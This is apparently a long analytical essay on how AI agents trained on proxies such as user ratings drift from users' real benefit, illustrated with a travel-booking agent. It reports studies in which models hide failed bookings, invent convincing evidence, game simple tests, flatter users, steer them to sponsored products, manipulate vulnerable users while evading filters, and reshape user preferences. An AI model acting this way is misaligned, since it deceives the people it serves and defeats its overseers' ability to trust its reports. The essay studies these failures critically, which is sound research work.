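Suppose an agent has ten hours to plan a trip. It spends *x* hours on visible polish, such as maps and a tidy summary, and *y* hours on accuracy, such as checking visa rules and connection times. The traveller's benefit is √x + √y, so the first hour on either helps her more than the tenth. She rates the plan on how it looks, so her rating, the proxy, is √x.

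| Hours on polish | Hours on accuracy | Proxy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Splitting the ten hours equally gives the highest benefit, 4.47. An agent that maximises the proxy spends all ten on polish, which reduces the benefit to 3.16.

Occasional checks on accuracy may help very little. Suppose the traveller checks the accuracy of one plan in twenty, the agent can't tell which, and accuracy counts as much as polish in the plans she checks. The agent's average reward is then √x + 0.05 × √y. It maximises this by spending about a minute and a half on accuracy, which raises the benefit only to 3.32.

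The developer can fix this by giving each check twenty times the weight, which restores the average reward to √x + √y. So premise 4 can fail even when feedback is sparse, but this requires the checks to be random, and the traveller's complaints aren't. Giving her complaints more weight won't make up for a visa rule that she never thinks about.

An experiment with shopping agents supports the third premise. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight language models choose between coffee products. The models had to request each detail separately. Given a vague goal, they chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29% when each request had a simulated cost of $10. They often didn't request the weight at all. When the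 instructions specified the lowest price per unit of weight, the rate fell only from 94% to 83%. The working paper has not yet passed peer review. Nobody had trained these models on a proxy for the test, so the experiment is evidence only about what agents neglect when resources are short.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the argument. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for her, but a constraint prevents all of them from rising without limit. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. She gives the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the agent increases the value of that proxy as far as it can.

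Their first theorem is that if an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one could still fall, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. This is why accuracy gets no time in the ten-hour example.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below whatever level one cares to name:

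- For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states that give her at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of guarantee. Under some technical assumptions, it holds when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it requires, the more of it there already is.

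In one illustration, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its proxy measures only two of them. Whichever two the designers choose, overall utility rises at first, then falls and ends below its starting point.

The ten-hour example doesn't meet the second condition, because accuracy can't drop below zero hours, so the benefit never drops below 3.16. Flight bookings are similar, since the loss from a wrong visa rule is usually limited to the trip and whatever depended on it. The second theorem better describes agents whose mistakes can cause losses with no such limit.

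#### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. In one, the agent would leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. But the agent would have to protect a long list of things nobody has written down.

Their other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the current state and gives the agent a new proxy, made up of the attributes where a small increase would now help her most. They assume that the agent wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Small improvements in each new proxy then make her better off, provided that the agent doesn't change too much between updates. Without the no-waste assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the agent off immediately.

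In the ten-hour example, suppose the agent spends nine hours on polish and one on accuracy, for a benefit of 4. The traveller tells it to care about accuracy instead. If it shifts one hour from polish to accuracy before each review, it reaches the best split by the fourth review. If it shifts eight hours before she looks again, it spends one hour on polish and nine on accuracy, and the benefit is again 4. An agent whose user gives two signals a year should therefore change its habits slowly between them.

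The two remedies work best together. If the agent keeps omitted attributes fixed, and each new proxy includes the attributes for which a small increase would help the person most and least, the process converges to the best state the person could have. The person must know which attributes those are at every update, but the traveller only complains about an early flight.

### Overoptimisation

The same rise and fall appears when developers optimise a language model against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

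One method of optimising, called best-of-n sampling, is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d × (α − β × log d). Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed that it held with up to 60,000.

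They connect the result to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose that flights on a route differ in value to the traveller with a standard deviation of €50, and that the agent's estimates contain an independent error with a standard deviation of €100. The real share of any score above the average is

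50² / (50² + 100²) = 20%

This holds when both are normally distributed. A flight that appears to be worth €200 more than average is therefore worth only €40 more. Picking the flight with the highest score still helps her, but by much less than the agent predicts.

Error of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Similarly, a booking agent that learned from ordinary itineraries to prefer shorter journeys might choose a connection that leaves only eighteen minutes to change planes.

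More data made the proxies harder to overoptimise, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. That threshold doesn't apply directly to methods such as PReF, which learn most of the reward function from other people's data.

#### Later findings

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

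Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks a loss. More feedback raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41%.

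With best-of-n sampling, K is a little less than log *n*. So, very roughly, an agent gains little from choosing among many more candidates than it has relevant comparisons. An agent that scores 5,000 itineraries with a reward function based on a few dozen choices gains little from the extra candidates, unless it also has a good prior from other travellers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons rated by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact formula. Like the 2022 study, this one used no human raters.

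### When optimising a proxy helps

All these curves rise before they fall. In the ten-hour example, if an agent starts out spending no time on polish, improving its ratings helps the traveller until the agent reaches the equal split. The gold scores also rose at first, which is why reward models are useful at all.

The premise that goals compete for resources can also fail. If the agent wastes half its time checking the same airline twice, the developer can train it to use that time to find cheaper flights without making the rest of the booking worse. Some goals also hardly compete with others. Getting the date right, for example, takes the agent a moment and makes every other part of the booking more valuable.

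Developers can also limit how much they optimise the proxy, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several earlier works for this response. But knowing when to stop is difficult, because the proxy keeps improving after the user's benefit has peaked. Gao and colleagues could see the turning point because they had the gold model. For a real user, the developer would need separate evidence of benefit, such as a careful review of a few trips.

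### Engagement and inconsistent preferences

A proxy can mislead even a company that only wants to help its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study an online platform that tries to maximise its users' benefit but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

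Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The platform shows a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and the time spent on each item would be worth *W* elsewhere. The impulsive self insists on another item with probability *p*, whatever the reflective self wants. The reflective self's expected benefit and the expected session length are

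benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as she will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

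A session of ten items may therefore be worth 10 to the user or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from its length. If the platform can change only how compulsive the content is, the setting that maximises session length always leaves her with no benefit, and making the content any more compulsive causes her to quit. Content can also become more enjoyable and more compulsive together, in which case engagement is a good guide to her benefit only up to a point.

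Session length is a poor target for a delegated agent, since the traveller wants to spend less time arranging flights. Continued use is a better target, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to come back. But she comes back whenever the benefit is above zero, so her return shows that the agent helps her but not how much.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to count only the reflective self's preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption doesn't fit everyone, since some people who keep eating potato chips really do want more.

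### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a feedback proxy in a widely used product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

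OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

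Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training pushes a model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will probably show an improvement. The only other kind of evidence was the testers' doubts, which OpenAI gave less weight.

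OpenAI's explanation fits the proxy argument well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training a model with and without the new ratings signal, with everything else unchanged, would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

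OpenAI said in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, though probably a better one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and their reactions helped OpenAI notice the sycophancy within days. An agent adapted to one traveller has only one user, so it could flatter her for years before anyone noticed.

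### When the provider's interests differ

OpenAI says the sycophancy was unintended, but a provider may also choose a proxy because it suits the provider. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect most successful agents to be "platform agents", which are controlled by large technology companies and serve those companies' interests. Such an agent could favour the company's own products, or those of sellers who pay the company. It could also make leaving difficult, because after years of learning about a user it would serve her better than a new agent would. Her continued use would then partly measure how hard it is to switch.

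They argue for "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for the user and could run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They call for open standards, regulation to stop platforms shutting out competitors, and public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own. Their work is a position paper, and they base their predictions about agents on how platforms already behave.

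Some of the incentives now exist. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that the advertisements may appear below answers for some users of ChatGPT's free and cheaper plans, while Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of advertising. In October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (2026) described a trial programme in which Shopify pays an agent's developer 0.3% of an order for a promoted product. Stores can add to this commission, bringing the total to 1.5% in one example. The agent sees the commission beside the product's price. In its documentation, Shopify asks developers to disclose the arrangement but doesn't name any developers that have joined.

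Even if every seller pays the same commission, the provider's interests may differ from the traveller's. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggesting that ChatGPT could recommend the best hotel and take the same cut from any of them. This would remove the reason to prefer one seller to another. But if the cut were 3% of the price, the provider would earn €9.30 on a €310 flight and €7.20 on a €240 flight. A fixed fee would remove that difference, but the provider would still earn money from every completed booking, whether or not the traveller needed the trip.

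#### Tests with sponsored products

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, as described by SoylentNews, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how 23 language models handle such conflicts. They gave the models hidden instructions to favour a sponsor and a choice between its flight, at $1,200 to $1,500, and another at $500 to $699. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT 5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%, although Claude never revealed the sponsorship when recommending that flight.

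View from the Wing objects that the more expensive flight is sometimes better, and that the models were only following instructions. Both points are fair. The experiment shows that most of these models would have steered users this way if a company had told them to, but not that any company does so.

Users can apparently avoid most sponsored recommendations by adding a short prompt of about thirty tokens. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and found that the best prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models and to zero for OpenAI's. The traveller could make such a prompt a standing instruction, but she would have to know that she needed one.

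An agent may also spend more of the user's money even when nobody has paid it to. In a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights costing $198 more on average to users with wealthy profiles than to those with low incomes, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. Asking for the cheapest flight cut the gap to $20. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap of $208 remained after the same request. Wealthier people may well prefer better flights on average, so some of the difference could come from a reasonable assumption, but that assumption isn't reasonable for a user who has just asked for the cheapest flight.

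#### Satisfied customers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 participants each choose an e-book from a catalogue in which one title in five was secretly sponsored. City News Service reports that a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored book, to 61%, and that a "sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%. Participants also found the persuasive chatbot more satisfying than ordinary search. A developer who judged these systems by ratings or sales would therefore choose the one that steered people most.

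It is less clear whether the steering harmed participants. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports no significant decline in the share who kept the book. Perhaps the sponsored books were about as good as the others. Being steered to a different e-book may do a reader very little harm, whereas the sponsored flights in the other experiment cost about twice as much as the alternative.

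Some people would knowingly let advertising influence a shopping assistant if it were free. In a survey of 4,250 consumers in four countries, reported in The Paypers' *Consumers accept ad-influenced AI shopping tools*, 43% preferred this arrangement, 27% would pay for an impartial assistant, and 40% said advertising would reduce their trust in the recommendations. However, the consultancy's question was hypothetical, and respondents who expected a few advertisements may not have expected to pay double for a flight.

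#### What an independent agent could fix

An agent that works only for the user can search across platforms. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) compares a user who enters one shopping platform with an agent that queries all of them and can therefore find a suitable product in any catalogue that carries it. The agent still has to use websites whose owners have their own interests. *CAVEAT* (2026) provides a way to test whether those interests influence the agent. It keeps the user's decision the same, varies the platform's incentives and checks whether the agent still reaches the best outcome for her.

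However, making an agent independent doesn't give it a better measure of the user's benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a browser plug-in that reorders a platform's content purely for the user's good. If the plug-in can observe only her behaviour, it too will have to favour whatever keeps her engaged. An agent advocate for the traveller would earn no commission, but it would still have only two corrections a year to learn from.

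## When the agent shapes the feedback it learns from

Even an agent that works only for the traveller can influence the two corrections she gives it. It writes the summaries she reads, chooses how to present each flight, and gets her used to a certain way of travelling. If a developer trains the agent on her reactions, it will learn to do whatever makes them more favourable, even if it has no plan to deceive her.

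An agent can shape her feedback in three ways:

| What the agent affects | Example | What would change her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees | The airline's website fails to add her suitcase, and the agent's summary leaves this out | Seeing the airline's own record |
| How she judges what she sees | She hesitates over a non-refundable fare, and the agent praises her eye for a bargain | Reading the same facts without the praise |
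| What she wants | The agent books premium seats until she no longer likes ordinary ones | Perhaps nothing, though she would have objected a year ago |

### When the user judges a report

Theoretical work on RLHF had usually assumed that people see everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped this assumption. In their model, the user sees only an observation, such as a booking summary, and judges it by what she thinks probably happened. Her score for a course of events *s* is

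G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here *o* is what she sees when *s* happens, B(s′ | o) is the probability she then assigns to s′ having happened, and G(s′) is the true value of s′ to her. Training on her ratings therefore maximises how good the agent's work looks to her.

Suppose the airline's website fails to add the traveller's suitcase on one booking in five. If the agent tells her, she adds it herself, which takes €10 worth of her time. If it doesn't, she pays €70 at the airport. The agent's summary mentions the suitcase only when there is a problem. When the summary doesn't mention it, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the suitcase is missing from the booking.

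| What the agent does | Average loss as she judges it | Real average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports every failure | €4.80 | €2 |
| Hides every failure | €3.50 | €14 |

An agent that maximises a user's ratings will hide failures from the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than the best possible agent would, and the user overestimates its work by more than they would overestimate the best agent's.

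The other failure they describe is overjustification, in which the agent makes the user less likely to underestimate it but leaves her worse off. Suppose the traveller is warier and puts the chance of a missing suitcase at 10%. A summary that doesn't mention the suitcase now looks to her like a loss of €7. The agent could send a full log proving that it added the suitcase, which takes €5 worth of her attention to read. She will rate the log above the short summary, although she would have been €5 better off without it. At 10%, the agent also still gets a better rating by hiding a failure, since an admitted failure looks like a loss of €10 rather than €7. The agent would then send long proofs of its successes and leave out everything that went wrong.

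Lang and colleagues consider the case where what the user sees depends only on what happened, not on chance. They prove that, in their model, an agent trained on her ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it isn't truly the best agent and the truly best agent wouldn't have earned the highest ratings.

The problem disappears if the user reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. A traveller who knew that her agent hid every failure would put the chance of a missing suitcase at 20%, and would prefer an agent that admitted its failures. But she can learn that her agent hides failures only when a trip goes wrong, and then she may blame the airline instead.

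Developers could instead estimate what users believe when they read a report, and correct for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of an agent that installs software and shows the user a log. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Sometimes the ratings don't contain the necessary information, because two outcomes of different value look identical in the log.

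They also suggest combining many quick ratings with a few based on full inspection. In the suitcase example, an easier solution is to let the traveller see the airline's confirmation as well as the agent's summary.

#### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar problem with real evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first was trained with reward models that imitate human judgements. The second was rewarded based on whether its code passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

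The researchers then had 35 people judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model. The table shows how training changed their judgements:

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
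|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models' work hardly any more correct. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two possible answers ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become lazier, since they spent about as long on the trained models' work as before.

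The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators thought of. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

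This makes approval weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers both before and after training. With the figures in the first row, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.80 / 0.41, or 1.95, before training, but by only 0.80 / 0.651, or 1.23, afterwards. A developer who gave approvals the same weight as before would overestimate the trained model's accuracy.

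When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were actually correct, the models misled people far less often. That remedy works for facts, such as whether a suitcase is on the booking, but not for the traveller's preferences, because nobody has the correct answers to train on. The researchers also tried a detection method that almost perfectly identifies flawed code from a model deliberately trained to produce it, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

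The models were small even for 2024 and the tasks were hard, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents. The time limits weren't unusually harsh, though, since the traveller spends about ten seconds on an itinerary and sometimes doesn't look at it at all.

### Playing on the user's judgement

A user who can see all the relevant facts may still give a high rating because the agent flattered or reassured her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Language models played the users in four settings:

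| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

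These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking assistant's tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, so claiming success was another case of deceptive inflation. The model also learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, so that a failed booking would no longer matter to her. If she changed her mind for this reason, she might even thank the agent for its concern.

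Not every user would reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A small minority is easy to miss in an audit. A developer who reads the conversations of 35 randomly chosen users has only about an even chance of including anyone from the 2%. It takes 149 users to raise that chance to 95%.

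#### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly declined, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. The model did score better on safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence.

They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

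Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect the problem either. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a few real users would reward this kind of behaviour. This is plausible, since users' ratings probably contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update. The study doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a product that also trains on other signals.

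#### How real users rate such conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for related patterns that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or did next.

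A language model rated each conversation. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Flight booking is probably closer to software, unless the traveller also asks for personal advice, such as whether to visit an estranged brother. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself; a traveller who lets an agent pick her seat hasn't lost control of anything she values.

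To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers turned to a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm:

- Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more favourable ratings than average.
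- Users who had acted against their values, or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, gave much less favourable ratings. Many of these conversations contained expressions of regret, for example about sending a message the AI had written.

Users therefore seem to rate such conversations lower when they notice the harm. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different response. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

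Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage disempowering responses. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones. Ordinary preference training may therefore leave the problem largely unchanged.

This evidence comes from conversations, and an agent that acts for a user may affect her differently. Lang, Williams and their colleagues studied agents that took actions, but only in simulations. None of these results shows how often deployed agents learn to influence the people who correct them.

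### Feedback after the consequences

If users often rate an agent well until they discover what it did, a developer could ask for their ratings later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the wait by having a language model simulate the likely consequences of the user's decision. The user or another evaluator sees these simulated consequences before rating the assistant.

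In Liang and colleagues' main test, an assistant helps a simulated customer choose one of three products or none. The assistant can see each product's eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, she rates the conversation as soon as she chooses. In RLHS, she rates it only after learning something about what she bought, such as whether the television has the resolution she wanted. What she learns depends on the product, not on the assistant's description, so a false claim no longer improves her rating. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

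The researchers measured the real value of each purchase separately from the customer's rating:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid.

If the traveller needs a direct flight and the cheapest direct flight costs €280, buying one for €310 scores 0.90. Buying a one-stop flight because the agent called it direct scores −1.

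Each task used 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation, and 1,200 examples for testing. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the consequences. When the assistant learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. When it learned from ratings given in hindsight, both rose and the real value became positive, even when customers learned only part of the outcome. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

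The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study with real people, RLHS also improved their satisfaction and the value of their choices.

#### Why hindsight doesn't solve sparse feedback

A traveller who gives only two signals a year will probably give fewer if the agent has to wait until after the trip for her feedback. By then she has other things to do, and she may not remember which options the agent offered. If she books six weeks ahead, the agent will make four or five more bookings before it can learn from the first. Late feedback is also harder to interpret, because a miserable trip may be due to the weather rather than the agent's choices.

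Developers can simulate as many judgements as they want, but those judgements come from a model of the user. Developers can use them to train an agent not to hide a missing suitcase, since nearly everyone would object to that, but they can't show whether this traveller would pay €70 to avoid a stop. Developers could use simulated hindsight to train the agent to report honestly, and save the traveller's few real judgements for learning her preferences.

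Hindsight also fails when the user never learns the consequences. Even after landing, the traveller won't know that the agent left out a flight €40 cheaper. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most of the people who had acted on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

A later judgement is better informed, but it may come from someone whose preferences the agent has changed. Liang and colleagues treat the user's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In ordinary preference drift, the agent only has to keep up with changes it didn't cause.

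In their model, the user is always in some state θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another. If no single way for the AI to behave is best under every reward function she could come to have, the situation is normatively ambiguous. The developer then has to decide whether to go by her earlier judgement or her later one.

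Suppose the traveller starts out thrifty. She regards a premium seat as €60 worse than an ordinary one, once she takes the extra cost into account. After one premium flight she gets used to the comfort, and from then on a premium seat is worth €40 more to her than an ordinary one. The agent has ten flights to book. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which lead to these choices:

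| Whose preferences count | Seats the agent books | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time of each booking | Premium | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Premium | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | Ordinary | She can't legitimately change her mind |
| Those she would have had without the agent | Ordinary | The agent can't help her develop better ones |
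| Hers at each booking, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Ordinary | This may rule out almost any useful action |
| Hers now, ignoring later bookings | Ordinary | The agent can't plan ahead |
| Those that somebody has declared to be the right ones | Depends on the declaration | Somebody has to decide |
| All those she could come to have, with none worse off than without the agent | Ordinary | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

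In the first row, the agent loses €60 on the first flight and gains €40 on each of the other nine, for a total of €300. In the second row, her final self values all ten flights at €400. Her original self would count them as a loss of €600.

The table's apparent support for ordinary seats depends on the situation it describes. Suppose instead that the traveller is afraid of flying. She would pay €60 to avoid the distress of her first flight, but after it she enjoys flying and values that enjoyment at €40 a trip. The numbers are the same, yet many people would now want the agent to encourage her to fly, and she might be grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone can't always determine which influence is acceptable.

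An agent that serves a user's original preferences may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he then wishes he weren't one. Similarly, an agent might book detours to earn a traveller the airline gold card she longs for, and she might be unable to stand flying by the time she has it.

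#### Shorter planning

An agent that plans over fewer bookings has less reason to change the user's preferences. Under the first objective in the table, premium seats pay off only from the third booking, when the total reaches −60 + 40 + 40 = €20. An agent that planned only two bookings ahead would keep booking ordinary seats.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds in a simple class of cases, where the user has two possible reward functions and the change between them is permanent. An agent that maximises her reward at each moment and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if her average reward afterwards can exceed the best she could get without it.

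But short planning encourages other kinds of influence, so no planning length avoids both problems. Clickbait pleases readers at first but reduces their trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead may choose it when a more far-sighted one would not. A short-sighted booking agent might likewise announce a "last chance" fare every week.

#### Noticing the change

Carroll and colleagues use proofs and small invented examples, in which everyone's possible preferences are known, to show that an agent could gain by changing its user's preferences. They don't measure how often this happens or how large the changes are. They think standard RLHF resembles the second objective in the table, because people judge an answer after reading it. Hindsight feedback from the traveller resembles that objective even more closely.

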